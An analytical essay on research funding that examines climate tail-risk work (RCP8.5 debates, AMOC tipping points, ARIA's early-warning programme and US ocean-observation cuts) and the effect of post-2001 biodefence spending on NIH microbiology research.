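Climate modellers usually start with a scenario for the coming century's greenhouse gas emissions and use a model to estimate how much the world would warm. For years the highest scenario in general use was RCP8.5 (Representative Concentration Pathway 8.5), which implies about 4.3 °C of warming by 2100. Its successor, SSP5-8.5, had the highest emissions of the five main scenarios in the IPCC's sixth assessment.

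Critics of the temperature counts argue that RCP8.5 dominates research on climate impacts. A typical study compares it with a low-emissions scenario such as RCP2.6, as do the IPCC's charts of crop yields, floods, sea level, species loss and fire. A paper entirely about a world more than 4 °C hotter adds nothing to the count for 4 °C if it labels everything "RCP8.5", while a passing mention of the Paris targets adds one to the count for 1.5 °C. Much of the apparent shift could therefore come from authors restating the goal of climate policy.

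Some critics go further and say that impact research is too pessimistic. Studies often combine RCP8.5 with SSP3, a socioeconomic scenario with slow growth, especially in the poorest countries. The two are inconsistent because such a weak economy wouldn't burn enough fuel to produce RCP8.5's emissions. Studies that combine them assume the most warming and the least money to cope with it. On this view, climate scientists treat the worst case as standard and neglect moderate warming in a richer, better-prepared world.

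Jehn and his co-authors replied that they had also counted scenarios. Between the fifth and sixth assessments, mentions of RCP8.5 and of the lowest scenario each rose by about 10 per cent, while those of RCP4.5 stayed about level and those of RCP6.0 declined. They preferred to count temperatures because the RCPs hardly appear before the fifth assessment and so can't show a long trend, and because a single scenario can lead to very different amounts of warming.

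This is a fair defence of using temperatures to measure change over time, but it doesn't rebut the criticism that impact researchers already study high warming a great deal. If anything, heavy and stable use of RCP8.5 supports the critics. Jehn has also said he sees the gap mainly between 2 °C and 3.5 °C. A gap there would be worth filling, but most of that range is close to what forecasters expect.

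*Climate Endgame* drew a similar objection. In a letter to the journal that published it, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) argued that scientists should neither understate nor overstate catastrophic climate risks. Kemp and his co-authors replied that the risks were neglected, plausible and safe to study.

The disagreement over plausibility is partly about emissions. *Climate Endgame* notes that RCP8.5 is the scenario closest to the world's cumulative emissions so far, but accepts that cheaper renewable energy and new policies may change that. It also cites an estimate that higher economic growth could raise the likelihood of RCP8.5 by 35 per cent. This is a relative increase, so a 2 per cent chance would become 2.7 per cent. Some people also worry that frightening research leaves the public feeling helpless, but Kemp and colleagues find mixed evidence on the effects of fearful and hopeful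 messages.

Both sides of the dispute over neglect can be right, because they have different research in mind. Many studies examine what very high emissions would do to rainfall, harvests or flood heights, but few examine what people would do next. *Climate Endgame* itself cites an estimate that in the four main maize-producing regions, the yearly chance of losing more than 10 per cent of production rises from 7 per cent at 2 °C of warming to 86 per cent at 4 °C. An agricultural scientist can produce such an estimate with a climate model and a crop model. Economists and political scientists have no comparable standard model for estimating whether governments would then ban food exports and how many people would go hungry as a result.

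Research on the physical side of climate tail risk has benefited from mainstream climate science. Kemp and colleagues made worst-case maps by combining published results from nine ordinary climate models with published population projections. They found that about 2 billion people could be living in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C by around 2070, compared with 30 million today. Here, mainstream work crowded in tail-risk research by supplying results it could reuse. This works best when the worst case can be studied by running an existing model with extreme settings.

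### The new scenarios of 2026

Before each round of international modelling, ScenarioMIP designs a set of scenarios for all modelling centres to run, so that their results can be compared. In May 2026, after news outlets attributed the group's latest paper to the IPCC, the IPCC pointed out that it does not run models or own the scenarios. It will assess the paper in its next report, together with the rest of the literature.

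The new set has seven pathways, called high, high-low, medium, medium-low, low, very low and low-negative, and its upper end is lower than before. To explain the change, *GCMagicc v1* (2026), which presents a fast statistical imitation of climate models, describes RCP8.5, SSP5-8.5 and the next scenario down, SSP3-7.0, as "rather implausible" under current policies. The old upper end could return only if governments reversed their policies despite strong economic forces that favour renewable energy. Kemp and colleagues' figure of 2 billion people in extreme heat relies on SSP3-7.0, so it now looks less likely than it did in 2022.

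Mainstream funding is partly responsible for this. Abraham and colleagues report that between 2010 and 2024 the cost of solar electricity fell by around 90 per cent and that of onshore wind by 70 per cent, helped by early public support and investment. Some decline in the share of RCP8.5 studies would therefore be a sensible response.

However, emissions are only one route to extreme warming. The other is a climate that responds more strongly to carbon dioxide than scientists expect. The usual measure is equilibrium climate sensitivity, S, the eventual warming from a doubling of the concentration. If we ignore other gases and start from a pre-industrial concentration of 280 ppm, the eventual warming at concentration C is roughly

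warming = S × log₂(C / 280)

| Sensitivity (°C per doubling) | Eventual warming at 550 ppm | Eventual warming at 700 ppm |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.4 °C | 3.3 °C |
| 3.0 | 2.9 °C | 4.0 °C |
| 4.5 | 4.4 °C | 5.9 °C |

A world where CO2 stops at 550 ppm but climate sensitivity is 4.5 °C ends up hotter than one that reaches 700 ppm with a sensitivity of 3 °C. The full warming takes centuries because the oceans heat up slowly, but uncertainty about sensitivity also affects projections for this century. Kemp and colleagues note that in the previous round of models, the upper-quartile result for SSP3-7.0 was substantially hotter than the lower-quartile result for SSP5-8.5, even though SSP5-8.5 has higher emissions.

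The IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity is 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. *Climate Endgame* gives an 18 per cent probability that it exceeds 4.5 °C. That seems high, since the IPCC also considers it very likely that sensitivity lies between 2 and 5 °C, which leaves at most a 10 per cent chance that it lies outside that range. But even a 5 per cent chance would matter, because moderate emissions could then cause more than 4 °C of warming. Retiring SSP5-8.5 does not rule out such high sensitivity, nor does it rule out thawing permafrost or a drying Amazon releasing enough carbon to raise concentrations further than the scenarios assume.

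After the change, tail-risk researchers can still study the most sensitive models under the medium pathway, which modelling centres will run anyway. But the standard runs may no longer include a simulation of a 5 °C world. A fast emulator may help fill this gap. *GCMagicc v1* could be applied to both the old and the new scenarios without retraining. An emulator learns from existing models, though, so it probably can't reproduce an abrupt change that those models leave out.

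### Why attention moved to lower temperatures

Neither temperature count includes data on research funding, and neither paper attributes the shift to funding. Jehn and colleagues think the most obvious explanation is that scientists were meeting the demands of policymakers. They also mention the IPCC's need for consensus and climate scientists' habit of erring on the side of "least drama", which years of accusations of alarmism have probably strengthened. Kemp and colleagues give similar reasons and add that complicated risks are harder to study.

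The timing best fits policy as the cause of the shift towards lower temperatures. Governments formally adopted the 2 °C goal at Cancún in 2010, and the next assessment focused more on 2 °C. They added the aspirational 1.5 °C goal in Paris in 2015, and 1.5 °C made up nearly half of the temperature mentions in the assessment after that. Jehn, Kemp and colleagues credit the Paris Agreement with the shift, but the fifth assessment came out before it, so if policy was the cause, the Cancún decision must be part of the explanation. Climate finance doubled between 2019 and 2024, too late to have started the shift, though earlier spending may have contributed. The targets presumably also encouraged clean-energy investment, so low-temperature research and mainstream funding could have risen together without either causing the other.

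Scientific caution doesn't explain why later IPCC assessments shifted toward lower temperatures. The first four covered higher and lower temperatures about equally, and the scientists who wrote them were presumably just as cautious. Caution may help explain why so few scientists went on to write about social collapse, which no assessment has covered in depth.

Jehn, Kemp and colleagues found that lower expectations of warming were not enough to explain the sixth assessment's focus on lower temperatures. When they wrote, the median projection under existing policies was still 2.5 to 2.9 °C of warming by 2100, well above the temperatures that dominate that assessment. Estimates of climate sensitivity had narrowed at both ends, making both very low and very high warming less likely. The last three IPCC assessments also mention a broadly similar spread of years, so the focus on lower temperatures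 does not reflect a switch to nearer dates, when the world would be cooler.

Governments also influence research by deciding which reports the IPCC writes. A special report gives scientists a deadline and an audience for papers on its subject. Kemp and colleagues believe that the report on 1.5 °C triggered further research in this way, and they proposed one on catastrophic climate change. Such a report would direct attention to the subject at little cost, since the experts who write IPCC assessments volunteer their time. For the current cycle, which ends in 2029, governments have instead commissioned a special report on cities, along with guidance on measuring short-lived pollutants and carbon dioxide removal.

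None of the counts shows whether the amount of research on high warming fell. Mentions of temperatures above 2 °C dropped from about half of the total to 14 per cent, but their number would have fallen only if total mentions grew by less than a factor of 50/14, or about 3.6, from the earlier assessments to the sixth. Even a fall in their number wouldn't necessarily mean less research, because one mention of "4 °C" in an IPCC report may summarise one paper or fifty. Jehn and colleagues also searched Google Scholar and Web of Science directly and found a similar pattern, but with too many false matches to give firm numbers.

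Mainstream institutions have paid for some of this work. The World Bank, for instance, published *Turn Down the Heat*, a series on a world 4 °C warmer. A better test of crowding out would track grants and careers to establish whether the people who now model routes to 1.5 °C would otherwise have studied famine at 4 °C. Many of them are specialists in energy systems, and given Myers's evidence on how hard it is for scientists to change subject, most would probably have stayed in energy research.

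## Research on climate tipping points

Researchers who study abrupt changes in the oceans and ice sheets can use existing ships, satellites and climate models, unlike those who study famine or war in a much hotter world. Mainstream funding should therefore be more likely to crowd in tail-risk research here than elsewhere in climate science.

The usual example of a tipping point is the collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries heat north. Warm, salty water flows north near the surface, cools, and becomes saltier as sea ice forms and leaves its salt behind. This makes the water dense enough to sink, and it returns south along the ocean floor. Global warming heats the surface water and dilutes it with melted ice, which makes it less dense and less likely to sink. As the circulation weakens, it carries less salt north, so the water there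 becomes even less dense. Past some threshold, this feedback could keep weakening the circulation even if the warming stopped.

Voosen (2026), in *Shifting currents*, a feature for *Science*, describes the possible results. North-western Europe could cool sharply, the Asian monsoon could weaken, and the sea could rise by up to 30 centimetres along the east coast of the United States. Most climate researchers think the circulation is more resilient than these scenarios suggest. It may not have a fixed threshold. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, cite a review that put the threshold, with low confidence, between 1.4 °C and 8.0 °C of warming. They also point out that in some models the circulation collapses in one run and survives in another with identical emissions.

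### What a study of collapse uses

A study of collapse needs to know how strong the circulation is now. The main source is the RAPID array, a line of moorings that British and American scientists have kept in the Atlantic at about 26°N, between the Bahamas and the Canary Islands, since 2004. The deep currents are too slow and too widely spread to measure directly across a whole ocean. Instead, sensors on the moorings record temperature, salinity and pressure at many depths. From these, oceanographers work out how pressure differs between the two sides of the Atlantic, and hence how much water flows between them. The University of Miami, which runs part of the array, describes how scientists combine this with other measurements. In simplified form:

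strength of the AMOC = flow through the Florida Straits + wind-driven surface flow + flow in the upper part of the rest of the ocean

The last term is negative because most of that water moves south. Satellites provide the wind data. The calculation also assumes that equal amounts of water cross the line northward and southward, which determines the part of the flow that can't be calculated from the moorings alone. The result is about 17 million cubic metres a second, or roughly 17 times the flow of all the world's rivers.

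Several organisations paid for these measurements, for different reasons. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the American weather and ocean agency, has measured the flow through the Florida Straits since 1982. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of U.S. In Situ Ocean Observation Networks* (2026), it does so partly with a disused telecommunications cable on the seabed. Weather forecasters would want the satellite winds whether or not anybody studied the AMOC. EDMED, a European directory of marine data, records that Britain's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) fund RAPID, the mooring programme, with support from NOAA, and that one of its aims is to assess the risk of rapid climate change. RAPID was therefore partly a tail-risk project from the start, rather than just ordinary oceanography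 that happened to help tail-risk research.

RAPID has benefited ordinary science in return. The array recorded a steep decline in the circulation beginning in 2009, caused by unusual winds. Voosen reports that the decline probably contributed to a freezing European winter and an active hurricane season the next summer. Such uses help keep the array funded. AMOC Community's *RAPID Datasets* warns users that continued funding depends on convincing NERC that the data are useful. That case is easier to make if the data also help explain recent weather than if they matter only when the circulation collapses.

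The other main input is a climate model. The best-known recent study of AMOC collapse, by René van Westen and two colleagues at Utrecht University, used the Community Earth System Model, a general-purpose model developed mainly at the National Center for Atmospheric Research with NSF money. Carbon Brief's *The climate papers most featured in the media in 2024* describes it as the first study to identify an AMOC tipping event in a cutting-edge climate model. The researchers added fresh water to the simulated North Atlantic very gradually until the circulation failed, then looked for a measurable sign that preceded the failure. This required a long simulation on the kind of supercomputer that governments buy for every branch of science. Three researchers could not have built the model just for this study, so it is hard to dispute that mainstream funding crowded in tail-risk research here.

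### The growth of the subject

In the mid-2000s, Tim Lenton and John Schellnhuber led the first systematic search for parts of the climate system that human activity could tip this century. They drew their evidence from past abrupt changes, the physics of feedbacks, and abrupt shifts in some ordinary climate projections. In IAI's *Tipping points and the Earth's system*, Lenton recalls that some colleagues derided them.

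Politics also encouraged research on tipping points. According to Kopp and colleagues, the 2008 paper that set out the idea acknowledged that few tipping points were convincingly established, but justified studying them by citing the growing political demand for binding temperature targets. Those targets seem to have drawn other researchers towards studying low levels of warming, but they increased interest in tipping points because a threshold in the climate system is an argument for a temperature limit.

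When Kopp and colleagues wrote, the Web of Science database contained more than 2,200 papers on tipping points, an average of a little over 100 a year since 2005. *A large-scale bibliometric analysis of global climate change research* (2021) counted 1,582 papers on climate change in 2001 and 15,311 in 2018. Tipping-point research has clearly grown, and since the label hardly existed before 2005, its share of climate research must have grown too.

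Kopp and colleagues point out that some of this growth is relabelling, since "tipping point" absorbed older terms such as "abrupt change" and "regime shift". The term has also spread to welcome changes that have nothing to do with catastrophe, such as the adoption of electric cars and the reduction of food waste. Without a yearly count that separates these out, nobody can say how fast research on dangerous tipping points has grown.

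*State of literature on cascades and tipping points*, a chapter of the *Global Tipping Points Report 2023*, to which more than 200 authors contributed, sorts the literature by topic. It finds that research has grown steadily overall since 1998, but with a "feast or famine" pattern within most areas, some of which go for years without a relevant publication. Sea ice, coral reefs and coastal flooding get a good deal of attention, while the effects of a chain of tipping events on people get much less. Policy papers deal far more with carbon regulation than with conflict, disasters or finance. Kemp and colleagues found a similar gap in research on extreme warming.

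Research on the physical science of tipping points has an established place in mainstream institutions. The European Union has funded projects dedicated to it since 2019. *Tipping Elements*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), describes plans for TIPMIP, in which modelling centres compare how their models behave near tipping points. The IPCC's sixth assessment often discussed tipping points alongside irreversible and abrupt changes rather than in isolation. The outline for the seventh, which governments approved in 2025, includes a whole chapter on abrupt changes, unlikely but high-impact events, and tipping points in the physical science volume. If the special report on 1.5 °C is a guide, scientists will write papers in time to be assessed in that chapter.

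### Models built for other questions

Climate models built for mainstream research may not suit the study of tipping points. They exist mainly to project gradual warming, and their designers had good reason to leave out slow or poorly understood processes that seldom affect a forecast for 2050. GESDA's *Tipping element modelling and forecasting* says that the current generation of models often struggles to represent tipping elements, and that some models omit them entirely. Ice sheets are easier to model than the Amazon, where living things are part of the system. A model that lacks the relevant mechanism will never show a collapse, and a reader could easily mistake that for evidence that a collapse is unlikely.

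Models may also overstate the risk that the Atlantic circulation will collapse. Voosen describes a simulation, presented in February 2026, in which atmospheric carbon dioxide quadrupled. The circulation weakened by 40 per cent over about 20 years and then recovered. When researchers ran a coarser version of the same model under the same conditions, the circulation collapsed. The finer version could represent currents flowing through narrow straits, which seems to have made the difference. In two other recent sets of simulations, with realistic melting from Greenland and up to 7 °C of warming, the circulation weakened by about 40 per cent but did not collapse. Simulated collapses often depend on far more fresh water than scientists expect Greenland to supply.

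Van Westen still sees a substantial risk. He and his colleague Henk Dijkstra argue that collapse begins once surface water in the North Atlantic gains buoyancy overall, and even models that show no collapse tend to predict conditions that would cause this by 2063. He thinks a decline lasting about a century could start then.

Data collected for other purposes can also mislead tail-risk researchers. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used sea surface temperatures to argue that the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) was within decades of a tipping point. Temperature records are long, but the atmosphere strongly affects them, so they may be a poor guide to the currents below. Other researchers found that the study's statistical indicators tend to indicate a collapse regardless of the underlying data.

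New instruments have corrected some of these errors. Since 2014, the NSF and foreign partners have funded OSNAP, a second line of moorings that runs from Newfoundland to Greenland and Scotland. Its measurements show that most of the sinking happens further north-east than models suggested, and that one part of the circulation can weaken while another strengthens.

None of this is crowding out. Without general-purpose models there would be fewer studies of collapse, and probably worse ones, and a more detailed model exposed the weakness of the coarse one. But the number of papers overstates the mainstream's contribution, because shared tools make some questions easy to study without making the answers reliable.

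### Why Britain set money aside

The British government's special fund for tipping point research suggests that ordinary climate science was not already supporting the subject. In 2025 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that pays for ambitious, high-risk research, launched a five-year programme called Forecasting Tipping Points with an original budget of £81 million. According to ARIA's *Forecasting Tipping Points*, the budget is now £114 million, and the programme aims to build a basic working early warning system by 2030.

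The programme directors, Bale and Bohndiek, explain their reasoning in *Towards an early warning system for climate tipping points* (2024). The parts of the climate most likely to tip are often the least observed, because instruments there have to survive freezing temperatures or extreme pressure, and satellites can't see far below the surface. For example, nobody could yet measure how fast the Greenland ice sheet melts where it meets the sea. Bale and Bohndiek also judged that modelling of unlikely, high-impact events was at an early stage. They wanted sensors at least ten times cheaper than existing ones, so that a government might agree to pay for permanent monitoring for an event that will probably not happen.

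ARIA expected bids from teams who wanted to continue climate records that are vital for understanding tipping systems but "unsuitable for funding in the current landscape". Research councils mostly pay for new findings, and continuing a long-running measurement rarely looks new. Such work can therefore go unfunded even when the research budget is large and nothing has crowded it out.

Bale and Bohndiek also found that climate research was short of mathematicians, computer scientists and engineers. Both are biomedical physicists, and their programme encourages newcomers by paying for secondments and a large part of senior researchers' time. The programme is a useful exception, since Myers found that hardly any major funder pays scientists to change subject.

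Much of the work has still gone to established institutions. ECO Magazine's *NOC Awarded Funding to Enhance Climate Tipping Point Early Warning Systems* reports that the National Oceanography Centre, which leads RAPID, received more than £11 million, about 14 per cent of the original budget. According to the University of Reading's *Climate tipping points risks to be tested by next-gen models* (2025), the National Centre for Atmospheric Science leads another project, PROMOTE, which draws on seven British research institutions. Decades of ordinary funding trained these researchers and bought their equipment, and the earmark gave them a reason to work on this problem together. Some of them presumably put other research aside to do so, in which case mainstream research lost some of what tail-risk research gained.

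ARIA's *From signals to decisions* (2026) describes the state of the programme after eighteen months. Teams were assembling new ocean records, building autonomous instruments and improving models of the ice sheet, but they had not yet produced a warning system. The second phase concentrates on the subpolar gyre, a system of currents south of Greenland that is part of the wider Atlantic circulation. ARIA wants to test a first version of the warning system against a real decision, such as one by a government or a fishery, in late 2027. Applications for the new round close on 2 December 2026. ARIA concedes that a reliable warning may be impossible, but argues that better ocean observations would be worth having anyway.

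The length of funding is a harder problem than the amount. RAPID's figures suggest that the AMOC has weakened by nearly 2 million cubic metres a second since 2004, but the trend is not statistically significant. The array's chief scientist thinks it will take another decade of measurements to be sure, which a five-year programme can't provide. ARIA is looking for co-funders and a permanent home for its system, and it expects to build on existing observing networks. RAPID is also under pressure to economise. The National Oceanography Centre's *RAPID-Evolution* sets out plans for a cheaper array from 2027, with NERC paying for the British part out of its long-term budget.

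### The American cuts

Two activities are complements if shrinking one makes the other less productive. The second Trump administration has proposed deep cuts to the ocean-observing networks that AMOC researchers share with other users, which provides a rough test of whether mainstream climate research and tipping-point research are complements.

The largest dispute concerned the Ocean Observatories Initiative, five groups of instruments that the NSF runs in the Atlantic and Pacific. One group is in the Irminger Sea off Greenland, where sinking water feeds the AMOC. In May 2026 the NSF announced that it would remove four of the five, including the Irminger Sea group. AIP's *NSF reverses course on ocean observatory shutdown* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, reports that the agency had also asked to cut the network's yearly budget from $39 million to $8 million.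 On 17 June the Senate passed a bill to stop the removal, and the next day the NSF halted the removal. The table shows the situation in November 2026, based mostly on the Congressional Research Service's description.

| Observations | Proposed cut | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Irminger Sea array | Removal in 2027 | Still in place; future under review |
| Endurance Array, off Oregon and Washington | Removal | Out of the water by June; NSF promised to redeploy it |
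| Regional Cabled Array, off Oregon | None | Kept |
| Argo floats and drifting buoys | "Significant reductions" in NOAA's 2027 budget request | Undecided |
| NOAA's Florida Straits measurements | Possible retrieval of equipment, 2028–2031 | Unclear |

The AMOC instruments survived largely because they were grouped with instruments that have more immediate uses. Scientific American quotes a letter in which eleven senators from both parties warned of danger to coastal communities, and the Senate bill's sponsors talked about fisheries, weather forecasts and safety at sea. The Endurance Array is in a region that supplies about a quarter of the world's fish catch. An array that existed only to watch for the collapse of the AMOC would have had far fewer defenders. According to *AMOC Observation as Critical Infrastructure*, Nordic measurements of the same circulation have no such protection, since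 their funding comes from general institutional budgets and is not reserved for observation.

This isn't a clean test of whether tail-risk research depends on mainstream funding, because the administration's hostility threatened both ordinary climate science and tail-risk research. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had called for the government to break up or merge ocean research programmes that it blamed for "climate alarmism", and AIP mentions a ruling that set back the administration's attempt to break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research, home of the model that van Westen used. Most of the cuts to AMOC observations have also remained proposals, so the damage is largely a forecast. The dispute also concerned research budgets rather than clean-energy investment, and a collapse in solar panel sales would not have shut down any moorings.

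If the Irminger Sea array disappears, though, researchers lose its data whether the government was targeting them or someone else. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2026 study which found that removing American instruments from the global network would increase the error in estimates of ocean warming by about 160 per cent. Estimates of the AMOC's future depend on the same kinds of measurement.

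Britain's earmark of £114 million over five years could not fill such a gap. Even at $1.40 to the pound, it comes to about $32 million a year, less than the cost of running the Ocean Observatories Initiative alone.

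## Infectious disease research after the anthrax attacks and after Covid-19

Climate budgets have grown over decades, along with public concern and scientific knowledge, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the money. Infectious disease research has changed much more abruptly, twice. In autumn 2001, anthrax spores sent through the American mail infected 22 people and killed five, and within two years the government was spending over a billion dollars a year on research into defence against such attacks. In 2020, Covid-19 drew in scientists from across medicine. The timing of both events was unrelated to trends in the field, so a sudden change in research straight after either one was probably at least partly a result of it.

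After the anthrax attacks, the large new budget was for a catastrophe that might never happen, and scientists who studied ordinary microbes complained that it was crowding out their work. This is the reverse of mainstream funding crowding out tail-risk research, but displacement should work in much the same way in either direction, because both kinds of research need microbiologists, laboratories and expert reviewers.

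### A nearly fortyfold increase

Much of the new research money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the NIH. NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) reports that the institute spent $42 million on biodefence in fiscal 2001, which ended just as the attacks began, $187 million in 2002, $1,162 million in 2003 and $1,600 million in 2004. Biodefence rose from 2 per cent of the institute's budget to 39 per cent in three years. The NIH received a further $371 million for biodefence buildings in 2003.

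The sums were far larger than those in the grant calls Myers studied, and many scientists responded. NIAID was supporting 95 biodefence research projects in 2001 and expected to support 887 in 2005. Many of the scientists probably didn't have to change their work much, since someone who studies how one bacterium infects cells can use much of the same training to study plague.

### The open letter of 2005

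In March 2005 more than 750 microbiologists signed *An Open Letter to Elias Zerhouni* (Altman, Bassler and colleagues, 2005), protesting to the director of the NIH that biodefence was drawing money, institutions and scientists away from research that mattered more for public health. According to The Daily Princetonian's *Biologists criticize NIH focus* (2005), all of them had served on the NIH's microbiology review panels or received grants through those panels. They therefore knew the system well and had an interest in how it divided the money.

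The signatories counted NIAID grants before and after the start of fiscal 2001. "Model organisms" are microbes that biologists study to learn how microbes work in general.

| Subject of the grants | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change in total | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority bioweapons agents | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 17 times as many |
| Model organisms unrelated to biodefence | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |
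| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |

The last column, which was not in the letter, corrects for a flaw that NIAID pointed out. The first period lasted five years, but the second lasted only four years and four months. The correction assumes that the NIH awards grants evenly through the year. It leaves most of the fall for model organisms but removes about two-fifths of the fall for other disease-causing microbes. The second period also began in October 2000, a year before the attacks and two years before the largest budget increase, so the counts reflect both the effect of biodefence money and whatever was happening before it arrived.

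NIAID's more serious objection was that the signatories had looked at only four review panels. In 2000, 21 panels reviewed the bacterial physiology proposals that NIAID went on to fund, and by 2004 there were 30. As other panels took on this work, the original four could have approved fewer grants even if the total had stayed the same. NIAID also objected to the database used for the counts, which lets users search summaries of funded projects. The word "plague", for example, appears in more summaries than there are projects on the plague bacterium, so a text search overcounts grants on bioweapons agents.

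NIAID counted the awards from all the panels and found that grants for bacterial physiology rose markedly in 2003, as biodefence money arrived. But this total doesn't separate bioweapons agents from other bacteria, and the institute gave no figure for model organisms, where the signatories had found the steepest fall. In *Biodefense spending by the numbers*, an article for The Scientist, Miller compared the two sides' data and found them inconclusive.

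### Was the money additional?

NIAID's main defence was that biodefence money came on top of its ordinary budget. It argued that without this money the NIH would have received $1.5 billion less in 2003, because the government had already decided to spend it and would otherwise have given it to the Department of Defense or the Department of Homeland Security. California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds* reports that NIAID's director, Anthony Fauci, made the same argument.

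NIAID's figures support part of this. Its non-biodefence budget rose by 32 per cent, from $1,999 million in 2001 to $2,646 million in 2005, while non-biodefence spending across the whole NIH rose by 31 per cent. If biodefence had been taking money from NIAID's other research, the budget for that research should have grown more slowly than the budgets of institutes with little to do with anthrax, and it did not. The non-biodefence share of NIAID's total budget still fell from 98 to 61 per cent.

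However, comparing institutes can't show whether biodefence reduced funding for all of them at once. The NIH budget had doubled to about $27 billion by 2003, as promised. On NIAID's figures, non-biodefence spending that year was $25.0 billion, so the NIH reached the promised total only with biodefence money. Without the attacks, Congress might have kept its promise by adding ordinary research money instead. If so, biodefence displaced other medical research across the NIH, and it is wrong to claim that the agency would simply have had $1.5 billion less. We can't tell which would have happened, and Fauci's account of the government's intentions comes from a well-informed but interested party.

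The extra money also funded few additional projects. From 2001 to 2005, NIAID's spending on ordinary research project grants rose by 22 per cent, but the number of grants rose by only 1 per cent, from 3,242 to an estimated 3,280, after a peak of 3,478 in 2003. The average grant rose from about $408,000 to $495,000 a year. NIAID attributed the decline in the number of grants after 2003 to inflation once its budget had levelled off. The increase in funding may also have raised microbiologists' pay, as Goolsbee found for defence research, but NIAID's figures don't separate this from the general rise in research costs.

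NIAID also pointed out that in 2004 it funded 25.9 per cent of biodefence applications and 23.5 per cent of others, which suggests that it wasn't strongly favouring biodefence. But we would also expect similar success rates if scientists had moved into biodefence until the odds there were no better than elsewhere. The institute did not deny that scientists had moved, but replied that they were still contributing to knowledge of infectious disease. It compared them to the influenza researchers who turned to SARS when it emerged, which it said had not harmed influenza research.

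The budget data therefore show that NIAID's overall spending on ordinary infectious diseases did not fall. They do not show whether research on model organisms shrank, or whether the NIH would have had more money for ordinary research without the attacks.

The protest had little effect. Miller reports in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that 77 of the NIH's own scientists added their criticism and the director agreed to meet the organisers. Two years later, the letter's main organiser, Richard Ebright of Rutgers University, said that no substantive change had followed. Ross (2007) quotes him in *Misdirection of National Institutes of Health Research Priorities*, an article on an opinion site that is hostile to the biodefence programme.

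One of the letter's recommendations was that the NIH broaden its definition of biodefence to include basic research on microbes. This would have given the signatories a share of the protected money, and it would also have relabelled a large amount of basic research as biodefence.

### What the biodefence money bought

NIAID was already using a broad definition. It sorted dangerous microbes into three categories. Category A, the gravest, included those that cause smallpox, anthrax, botulism and plague. Categories B and C held agents that were harder to use as weapons or less likely to cause widespread harm. The list had more than 50 organisms, including influenza, drug-resistant tuberculosis, the SARS coronavirus and several common causes of food poisoning.

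Between 2000 and 2004, NIAID's research spending rose by 270 per cent for *Salmonella*, 560 per cent for *Shigella* and 617 per cent for *Campylobacter*, and the institute attributed much of this to biodefence. An attacker could put these bacteria in food, but they already make very large numbers of people ill, and most research on them would be worth doing even without the threat of bioterrorism. NIAID cited the increases to show that biodefence had helped public health. They also show that a good deal of biodefence spending did not go towards mass-casualty scenarios.

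Before 2003, the general microbiology budget paid for much of the research on anthrax and plague. NIAID then moved many of these studies to the biodefence budget, which freed general funds for research on other microbes. Part of the growth in biodefence funding was therefore existing work that NIAID had reclassified.

Project grants made up $477 million (30 per cent) of the $1,600 million biodefence budget in 2004, compared with 62 per cent of NIAID's other spending. Much of the rest presumably went on laboratories, research centres and contracts to develop drugs and vaccines. *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs* describes federal construction grants for 13 regional and two national biocontainment laboratories, where scientists can work safely with dangerous microbes. Planners intended these laboratories for both biodefence and newly emerging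 diseases, so they support both kinds of research.

The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a federal agency that pays companies to develop and supply emergency medicines, also supported both kinds of work. According to *The pharmaceuticalisation of security*, its contracts for new products against anthrax, botulism, smallpox, and radiological, nuclear and chemical threats came to more than $2 billion. These contracts were largely for buying medicines to use in a mass-casualty attack, so the total overstates how much research they funded. *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research* reports that BARDA also awarded $959 million from 2010 to 2019 to develop antibiotics, which patients need even without an attack.

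Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, estimated that federal agencies would spend $12.9 billion in fiscal 2017 on protection against health emergencies of all kinds. About 13 per cent was for bioterrorism and 10 per cent for pandemic influenza and emerging diseases. Over half was for general purposes, such as strengthening hospitals and public health departments or developing medicines against several threats. The total is therefore several times the spending on biological catastrophe, and only part of the spending in even the narrower categories was for research.

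A mass-casualty attack is also different from an extreme pandemic. Anthrax can kill many people where an attacker releases it, but it rarely spreads from person to person, as smallpox and influenza do. Ross cites the arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg, who estimated that the government was spending more than ten times as much each year on anthrax research as on influenza research. Leitenberg believed that Washington had exaggerated the bioterrorist threat, so his comparison isn't neutral, but it suggests that the government based its spending more on the most recent attack than on the worst possible outbreak.

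### More papers, at a higher price

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested whether the funding boom had increased research on anthrax and the Ebola virus, two of the agents it was meant to cover. They compared papers from before and after 2002, when new security laws took effect alongside the new money. The laws limited who could handle the most dangerous microbes, known as select agents, and required extensive records. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, traces the first controls to a 1995 case in which a man with white supremacist ties used forged letterhead to order plague bacteria by post. No law at the time prohibited him from acquiring them.

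The number of papers rose, and so did the inflow of new authors. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010) reports that the feared mass exodus of American scientists did not happen, though authors did come and go more quickly than before. The cost per paper rose much faster. Morse gives the number of papers for each million dollars of American research funding:

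| Microbe | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (comparison) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

*Klebsiella* is a common cause of hospital infections, and the security laws did not cover it. Papers on it also became more expensive to produce, so something besides the laws was raising costs. Relative to *Klebsiella*, the cost of a paper rose by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

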